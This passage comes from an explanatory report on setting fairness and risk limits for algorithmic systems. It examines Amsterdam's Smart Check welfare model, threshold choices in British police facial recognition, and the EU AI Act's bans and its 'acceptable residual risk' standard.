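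The theorems rule out full equality on all the measures at once, but a team that starts with a poor model may be able to narrow several gaps together. This is a slightly weaker constraint than Lighthouse Reports describes when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

### The reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

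The same month, officials wrote in the summary of the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use nationality but was still biased by nationality. In the Dutch law-journal article *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) explain that such bias can be expected because every characteristic correlates statistically to some degree with protected ones. Developers can therefore remove the worst stand-ins for protected characteristics, but never all of them.

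The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals.

The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the model, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. It did the opposite among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between faulty applications and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

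The correction worked on the city's measure, making the share of wrongly flagged people almost the same in the two groups. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the national register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city had not noticed this because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

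The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in the 2023 pilot. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people for investigation, although the city had built it to send fewer. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a decision threshold that was too low. If the scores had been calibrated, a threshold of 0.56 would have meant that a wrong investigation counted as about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. But more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. So a score of 0.56 probably meant that the chance of something being wrong was much lower than 56%. According to Lighthouse Reports, raising the threshold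 would have easily fixed the extra flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city's project summary describes the pilot more favourably. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to check because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so there were no caseworker screenings from the same months to compare it with.

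The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of people.

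Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say definitely the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias.

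### Who had a say

City officials made most of the decisions, including the system's purpose, the fairness measure and the date of the pilot. They wanted the system to be more efficient and fairer than caseworkers. They consulted the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

Another outside adviser, the digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart, opposed it. He warned officials that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belonged to several groups at once, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The size of the pilot supports his concern about detection. Splitting 1,600 applications by four yes-or-no characteristics gives 16 groups, with an average of 100 applications each. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, each group would contain about ten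 wrong flags, too few to compare reliably. In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project, and the alderman ended it a few weeks later.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, gave a voice to the people Smart Check would assess. Officials first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design work began. Its members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop. They objected to the use of year of birth, the amount of personal data involved and the lack of democratic control. The team removed age and some other variables and took more care with personal data, but continued the project.

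In its summary, the city credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in development. That is a fair account of which variables the model used, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the project ended, since the city ran the pilot over the council's objection and stopped it 20 months after receiving the advice.

Elected councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. Councillors had more influence after the pilot. Two parties requested a technical session on the evaluation, and in April 2024 the council endorsed the alderman's decision. IJmker thought the many protocols had obscured questions the council should have debated, including what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

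### The objection to the system itself

The Participation Council wanted a red line against screening welfare applicants by algorithm, not a stricter fairness limit. Its members argued that running every applicant's data through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, a question that applies even to a model with equal error rates for every group.

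The proportionality argument depends partly on performance. If Smart Check had halved groundless investigations, the council would have had to weigh that gain against the loss of privacy. The rights argument would stand even if the model were perfect. Other benefit recipients appear to share the council's distrust. A study summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of it.

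Caseworkers already screen every application, and the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the project also meant choosing to go back to that process. Developers can at least measure a model's bias on thousands of applications and try to correct it, while nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

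This is a strong argument against anyone who rejects Smart Check only because it is biased, but a weaker one against the recipients, who did not defend the caseworkers. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, whether the existing system discriminated, she said it did and that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and its own distrust of people on benefits. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

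The city had also done little to explain publicly why it needed machine learning. Meuwese and colleagues found the choice of variables well documented, but no reason for using a learned model or for passing over simpler rules that people could understand more easily. In an October 2023 letter, the City of Amsterdam (2023) rejected a general ban on algorithms as neither possible nor desirable, citing cars that scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. But welfare recipients got the outcome they wanted for welfare applications. In March 2025, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said it would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

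### Did the limits work?

The fairness test led Amsterdam to end Smart Check after one pilot lasting a few months, at an estimated cost of €535,000. The national government, by contrast, had gone on accusing parents for six years. Choosing the fairness measure beforehand helped, because a team with four measures and half a dozen groups to compare can usually find some result that makes its model look fair.

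The project failed to produce a better screening system, and bias was not the only reason. If Lighthouse Reports is right about the pilot's results, the model increased the number of investigations without selecting cases much better. That would have been enough reason to reject it even if its errors had affected every group equally.

The fairness limit was badly specified. A pilot tests only a sample, so it can show that a gap between groups is probably smaller than some amount, but it can't show with certainty that a model doesn't discriminate. The MASAI researchers faced the same problem and set a margin of 20% before their breast-screening trial. Amsterdam could have set a similar margin, for example that women must not be wrongly flagged over 20% more often than men.

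The city would then have known how large a pilot it needed. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of both men and women, the city would have needed about 8,500 applications, more than five times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of that size with 95% confidence. Officials could have collected them without putting applicants at risk by repeating the first test's method, in which a flag had no consequences, but they would have had to pay investigators for the extra work.

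The city also judged Smart Check by two standards. Before the pilot, it defended the model as fairer than caseworkers, a version of the rule that a new system should be no worse than the existing one. It then ended the project because it could not be certain the model was free of discrimination, a standard its caseworkers had already failed to meet. There are reasons to hold a new system to a higher standard, especially after the childcare scandal, but they don't justify leaving the existing process unchanged. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

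## Police facial recognition in Britain: a threshold chosen after purchase

Amsterdam's officials measured Smart Check's bias before they relied on it. British police did the reverse with the software that searches their national collection of custody photographs. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, upgraded that software in 2021. Police chiefs learned only in September 2024 that independent tests had found it more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. By then, they could quickly change only the decision threshold. They raised it, but returned it to its previous setting after forces complained about losing leads.

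### How a face-matching score works

Face-matching software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photograph on a list. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above the decision threshold counts as a possible match. The score is not a probability, and a threshold of 0.6 in one company's software may be stricter or laxer than 0.6 in another's. So nobody can set the threshold just by weighing the harm of a false match against the harm of a missed one, as the ambulance service could with calibrated probabilities. Someone has to run the software on people they can already identify and count the mistakes at each threshold.

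Police use the software in two main ways. In live recognition, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. In retrospective recognition, which all forces use, an officer submits a photo of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's CCTV, and the software searches a database of people police have detained.

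Raising the threshold cuts false alerts but misses more of the people police are looking for. Suppose a live system makes one false alert per 6,000 faces and recognises 89% of the people on its watchlist. A crowd of 60,000 would produce ten false alerts. If 100 people in the crowd are on the watchlist, officers also get 89 correct alerts, and about one alert in ten is wrong. If only ten are on it, officers get about nine correct alerts and ten wrong ones.

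### The 2023 tests of live systems

Those two rates come from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. London's Metropolitan Police had obtained Home Office money for the test in August 2021. The laboratory tested the Japanese company NEC's NeoFace software, which the Metropolitan and South Wales forces were already using.

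The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, mostly film extras and some police cadets, who walked repeatedly past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. It then replayed the video twice, first with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to count how often the software recognised them, and then without those photographs to count false alerts. Each count covered about 4,000 walks. The laboratory used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs so that rare errors would show up, split evenly between men and women and among Asian, Black and White people. It then scaled down the number of false alerts to estimate how many a watchlist of 10,000 would produce, which was about the largest the Metropolitan Police had used.

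The table applies the results to a crowd of 60,000 that includes 100 people on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Watchlist members found, of 100 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79 | Fewer than 3 |
| 0.62 | 82 | Fewer than 3 |
| 0.60 (NEC's default) | 85 | 8 |
| 0.58 | 88 | 16 |
| 0.56 | 94 | 39 |

With looser rules about which faces to process, the software found 89 people at a threshold of 0.60 and made the ten false alerts in the earlier example. Lowering the threshold to 0.56 finds nine more people and adds about 31 false alerts, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks a missed suspect is worse than three or four false alerts. If the crowd held ten watchlist members instead of 100, each extra person found would come with about 34 more false alerts. Shortening the watchlist from 10,000 photographs to 1,000 lowers the false-alert rate at 0.60 to one in 60,000.

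False matches differed between ethnic groups at the lower thresholds. At 0.56 the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks. At 0.58 it wrongly matched 11 Black volunteers, four Asian and no White ones. At 0.60 it wrongly matched at most seven people, and Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance. At 0.64 there were no false alerts. Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.60 and recommended that setting or above "where operationally possible".

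Seven people are too few to support much confidence in that judgement. All seven were Black or Asian. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of finding no White person among them would be about 1.5%. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the pattern was picked out after the fact. But Mansfield also estimated rates for each group from still photographs. At a threshold of 0.60 and with a watchlist of 10,000, he expected one false alert per 4,300 Black men, 4,700 Black women and 4,600 Asian men, and fewer than one per 10,000 for everyone else. The laboratory counted a system as equitable if it found no significant difference, whereas the Swedish breast-screening researchers had accepted the opposite burden of proof. With a small enough sample, a test will nearly always find no significant difference.

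Mansfield also tested NeoFace on retrospective searches. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first every time, so he called it equitable. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* accordingly lists "no demographic performance variation" for such searches. But this measure covers only people who are in the database. When the person isn't there, every candidate the software returns is wrong, and it would be more useful to know whose faces it returns. As in Amsterdam, whether the system looked fair depended largely on the choice of measure.

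### The search tool on the Police National Database

The national search tool uses different software, from Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images. The Home Office commissioned independent tests in winter 2023, about two years after the upgrade. Around then, the government told a parliamentary committee in a letter published by the UK Parliament that the algorithm "has been updated to improve performance" and that the laboratory was testing it.

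The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reused the volunteers' photographs and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

| Threshold | People in the database found | Wrong matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
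| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The wrong-match columns show the percentage of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. It was 0.4% for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people understates the rate for Black women. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

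A threshold of 0.90 removed the wrong matches, but the software then found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White ones and 87% of the Black ones. Police use these searches to identify missing or dead people as well as suspects, so the lower rate can disadvantage Black people even if it helps some suspects avoid identification.

A wrong match harms someone in the database by making them a potential suspect. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of the people wrongly matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people would make up 25% of the wrongly suggested top candidates, although they accounted for about 10% of arrests. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database and contains many more chance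 resemblances, so wrong matches at any threshold are probably more common in practice than in the laboratory.

### The threshold goes up and comes down

The public learned of these results on 4 December 2025. A few days later, Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* described how police chiefs had responded to them, based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. After hearing of the bias in September 2024, the council ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision the following month, after forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

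The Home Office's published summary omits the reversal, those percentages and the threshold in use, which the Home Office and the council refused to disclose to the reporters. The laboratory's figures suggest that the threshold is roughly 0.80 or lower. The Home Office states that at the police's operational setting the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches when the person is in the database, and in the laboratory that happened only at about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman outside the database produced a wrong match, which the Home Office describes as a bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

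At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number returning a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500. How much the police lost depends on how many of the other 10,500 searches had found the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut correct matches by only seven percentage points, which suggests that most of the lost leads were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and a blurred CCTV image can score low even when the match is correct, so the change may also have removed many good leads. Forces could have checked how many past leads between the two thresholds had identified the right person, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

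### Who could choose the threshold

Live systems came with a threshold already set. NEC chose 0.60 as the default, the laboratory tested a range around it, and Mansfield then recommended it as the minimum. He doesn't explain why NEC chose 0.60, and a company that sells the same product to many customers had no particular reason to consider what Londoners would tolerate. His recommendation left the forces free to go lower. A force can also change its software, and a threshold set for one system doesn't apply to another. Mason (2026), in *Equality impact assessment Live Facial Recognition*, records that Norfolk police switched from Corsight's software to NeoFace.

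For the national database, the Home Office bought the software, and the chiefs' council raised and lowered the threshold under pressure from the forces. *Police*, a parliamentary answer by a Home Office minister (Jones, 2025), describes the department as the provider and the forces as the users who had to assure themselves that they were meeting their equality duty. The forces therefore carried the legal duty for a system they had not chosen and a threshold they could influence only by lobbying, and they lobbied for the setting with more bias.

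Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, heard more than a year later, and the people in the database had no say at any point. In the office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

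### The case for more leads, and the reply

Police argue that the software only suggests possible matches. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both look for other evidence before acting. On this view, a wrong match takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed one may leave a violent person free to attack someone else. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* cites the investigation of a murder at the 2024 Notting Hill Carnival, in which searches produced early leads that detectives corroborated. A court convicted the suspects. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

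This is a serious argument, particularly in murder cases, where few people would object to detectives looking through a long list of possible faces. But it depends on reviewers rejecting wrong matches reliably, which is hard because the software has picked the closest lookalikes from 19 million photographs. The laboratory left human reviewers out of both studies, so its results don't show how many errors reviewers catch, or whether they catch them equally well for every group.

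In live recognition, review has failed at least once. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he produced identity documents, according to *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that backed his legal case. The force later paid him a settlement. A higher threshold might not have prevented the match, since close relatives can look very alike. In Mansfield's tests, a pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above any threshold he tried.

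Critics add that counting arrests misses much of the harm. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a wrong match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's trials, told Wilding and Boffey that wrong matches also divert police resources, and that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Liberty (2025), another civil liberties group, called it "deeply troubling" that police had kept using a system they knew to be biased. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias has affected anyone.

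An obvious compromise would be to allow a low threshold in murder cases and require a high one in shoplifting cases. The National Physical Laboratory says police may need to adjust the threshold for each use. The National Police Chiefs' Council instead changed a single setting for everybody, then reversed the change.

### What the courts have required

The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought over the force's use of live facial recognition in 2017 and 2018. The Court of Appeal found that use unlawful on three grounds (Tomlinson, 2020). It was not "in accordance with law", because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The force's data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires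 public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups.

On equality, the judges held that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software wasn't biased, and that the mere risk of discrimination created a duty to investigate, according to PILA's *England and Wales Court of Appeal finds use of facial recognition technology* (2020). They did not find that the software was biased. The Law Gazette reported that the breach covered the periods before and during the force's use of the technology.

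The Home Office upgraded the national database's software the year after this judgment. Wilding and Boffey report that the department's own tests in 2022 found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, but more wrong matches for women than for men. Independent testing came later. Bridges requires a force to find out about bias but sets no maximum error rate. The court in Bridges did not have to decide the harder question of whether a force may discover a large bias, reduce it and then deliberately restore it.

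Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition and lost in April 2026. In the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges held that the policy constrained officers enough. It allows deployment only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence places a particular person, and it sets rules for watchlists. The force had adopted the policy in September 2024, after the claimants began their action, and had removed some broad watchlist categories. The claimants did not bring a challenge under the equality duty or argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not need to rule on how many false alerts are too many. Thompson said he would seek to appeal.

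### The government's plans

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, a legal code of practice, and a watchdog. In extreme cases the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, which is a weaker power than the nuclear regulator's power to withhold a licence. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the formal response to a public consultation, adds that the watchdog will absorb the existing overseers.

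A promise to test sets no limit until someone decides which results count as a failure. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who will decide whether a given use is acceptable and how national standards will emerge. When he published his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

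### Setting the limit before buying

Before the 2021 upgrade, the Home Office could have set an acceptance criterion for bidders, such as requiring the software to find at least 95% of people who are in the database, wrongly match at most 1% of those who are not, and wrongly match no group more than twice as often as any other. By the laboratory's measurements, Cognitec's software would have failed at all five thresholds in the table. At 0.90 it finds too few people, at 0.80 and below it makes too many wrong matches, and at 0.85 it wrongly matches some Black and Asian people but no White people. The laboratory considered the differences at 0.85 too small to be statistically significant, so the Home Office would have needed a larger test to apply the third condition fairly.

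Doing this early lets the buyer still choose another product. Once police had the Cognitec software, every threshold meant either more bias or fewer leads. NeoFace was tested on nearly the same photographs in 2022, and a threshold just above 0.653 would have eliminated its wrong matches, apart from those between the identical twins, while missing 13 of about 4,000 correct ones, or 0.3%. Cognitec's software missed 8% at 0.90, the only tested threshold at which it made no wrong matches. Results on clear photographs may not carry over to CCTV, and NeoFace's figures did not exist in 2021. Even so, the choice of supplier seems to have mattered far more than the choice of threshold.

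Police forces would also have judged the higher threshold differently if it had been set before they bought the tool. They were used to a potential match in 56% of searches, so a drop to 14% seemed to make a working tool worse. If they had started at 14%, they would have compared it with having no matches at all.

The Home Office has tested the replacement software before putting it into use, and reports that some settings show no significant demographic variation. Police forces will be able to adopt the software from 2027. They may then ask for a lower threshold again, and the government has not yet said who could refuse such a request.

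## The EU AI Act: banned practices and "acceptable" residual risk

The Home Office bought its face-matching software without first stating which error rates would rule it out. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require companies selling such software to police forces in the EU to test it against limits set in advance. Article 5 of the Act bans a list of practices. Article 9 allows companies to sell high-risk systems if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. EU legislators chose the bans themselves but did not define "acceptable". They left that to the European Commission, which passed it to the European standards bodies, which in turn left it to the companies.

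### Whose judgement counts

The original Article 5 contained eight bans. They prohibit, among other things, using AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions, to give them social scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to predict crimes from personality profiles alone. Accuracy is no defence, so a city can't make social scoring lawful by showing that its scores are right. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

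High-risk systems include software that marks exams, screens job applicants, decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first, or assesses benefit claims, as Amsterdam's Smart Check did. The company that develops such a system, or sells it under its own name, is its provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

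In practice, the provider does both the judging and the defining. Neither phrase specifies this, but the Act makes the provider responsible for meeting these requirements. Most providers of high-risk systems, including those that rank emergency calls, also certify their own compliance. A national authority can investigate later and order a system off the market, but it would need its own view of what is acceptable.

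In the earlier example, the ambulance service set its own threshold: the software had to give top priority to 98% of life-threatening calls, which means missing 20 in every 1,000. Under the Act, a software company could set the threshold at 90%, pass its own test, judge the remaining risk acceptable and sell a product that misses 100 in every 1,000. The service could still require 98% in its contract, if it thought to do so before signing.

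Article 9 applies to the residual risk of each hazard and to the overall residual risk. The overall risk matters because small risks add up. If the software has 40 hazards, each likely to cause one avoidable death per million calls, a provider might accept each hazard on its own but find a total of 40 deaths per million too high.

### How practices join the list of bans

Authorities applying a ban still have to decide what falls under it. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban manipulation by subliminal techniques. By April 2023, according to the draft in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), legislators had added purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The draft covered techniques "likely to cause" significant harm, and the final text, in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, changed this to "reasonably likely". An authority has to decide how likely the harm is, whether it is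 significant, and whether the technique "appreciably" impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* can help with this assessment but are not binding.

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned live facial recognition by police, with some exceptions. Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove all the exceptions, but the final Act restored them. Police may scan faces in public in real time to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, a plain-language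 guide, describes Article 5 as an absolute prohibition but notes that the listed crimes must carry at least four years' imprisonment.

These exceptions mean the ban is not quite a red line, but it is much stricter than British practice. The Metropolitan Police's scans of passers-by at crime hotspots would be hard to fit within them. The ban does not cover searches of stored images, such as those on Britain's Police National Database, but the Act classifies such searches as high-risk.

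The most recent additions concern "nudification" apps, which the 2024 list did not mention. These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the nudification ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

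The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, or edits, such as a new background, that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual content. In exceptional cases, doctors may use such images to diagnose or treat someone who cannot consent. The ban on child abuse material exempts people with a legal right to handle it, such as police investigators and those testing whether a system's safeguards work. Developers may build models capable of producing either kind of material, because the bans apply to providers only once they put a system on the market or into service.

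The provider of a general image generator violates the bans only if the forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. According to the regulation's preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. If a provider's filters stop 999 out of 1,000 attempts and users make a million attempts a month, a thousand images will get through each month. The regulation does not specify whether that is few enough. Legislators had good reason to write the bans this way, since outlawing every system that could ever produce such an image would outlaw most image generators. But applying the bans now requires a judgment about acceptable residual risk, which the article was supposed to avoid.

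### Later dates for high-risk systems

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 9.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as emergency-call software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
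| High-risk systems within regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason was that the standards explaining how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Under the Commission's proposal, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules would have applied six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this and set fixed dates. Companies now know when the rules start, but the standards may not be finished by then.

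Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells its first copy of an exam-marking program in November 2027 may keep selling identical copies without ever complying with Article 9. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that would apply to the ambulance service's software.

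### The case for "reasonable"

The legislators disagreed about how far a provider must reduce risk. In 2021 the Commission proposed "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that nobody could apply this standard honestly, because a provider can always take one more precaution.

Suppose the maker of the emergency-call software can add a second model to check the first, and then a third and a fourth. Each added model costs $3 million a year. The second would prevent two deaths a year, the third would prevent one every five years, and the fourth would prevent one every 50 years. At $6.1 million per life, the benefits are about $12.2 million, $1.2 million and $0.12 million a year.

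| Test | Models the provider must add |
|---|---|
| As far as possible, ignoring cost | The second, third, fourth and any others that help |
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | The second |
| ALARP | The second and probably the third, whose cost is about 2.5 times its benefit |

The fourth model costs about 25 times its benefit, which is the kind of gross disproportion that allows a provider to stop under ALARP.

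Fraser and Bello y Villarino's evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law already used the phrase "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP, and a later edition of the standard excluded economic considerations. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. In practice, a manufacturer could show that it had reduced risks enough by pointing to the "state of the art", a vague term that in this field seems to mean current good practice. This is good evidence that the rule confused people and encouraged some to hide their reasoning, but it doesn't show that patients were worse off.

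Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, which courts have long used in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. Similarly, a safety check that added two minutes to every emergency call might correct some rankings but would delay every ambulance. The test can also be stricter than "as far as possible", because under it a provider should not sell a system that remains too dangerous for its benefits even after every available precaution.

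They acknowledge an obvious weakness in their proposal, which is that engineers would have to weigh other people's rights against their employer's costs, usually before anyone has used the system. They reply that "as far as possible" still requires this judgement but hides it in the "state of the art", which large technology companies do much to define. They cite a 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted from AI to keep up with OpenAI. They therefore want any doubt resolved in favour of safety, as under ALARP, and want regulators and the people a system affects to have a say.

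Parliament's amendments of June 2023 went some way towards this, and the final Act adopted only part of them.

| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's amendments | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk must be | Judged acceptable | *Reasonably* judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
| Design must reduce risk | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
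| Weighing safeguards against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |

The word "reasonably" does appear elsewhere in the final Article 9, in a limit that the Council proposed. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. The more sensible reading is that this limit excludes matters outside the provider's control, such as a shortage of ambulances. Read literally, it would also mean that providers don't have to judge whether a danger is acceptable if they can do nothing about it. That would be strange, because a danger nobody can reduce may be the best reason not to sell a system.

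Scholars are still trying to define "acceptable residual risk", which the Act leaves undefined. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it through precaution, proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Until a court rules on the phrase, a provider can't be sure that this interpretation is correct.

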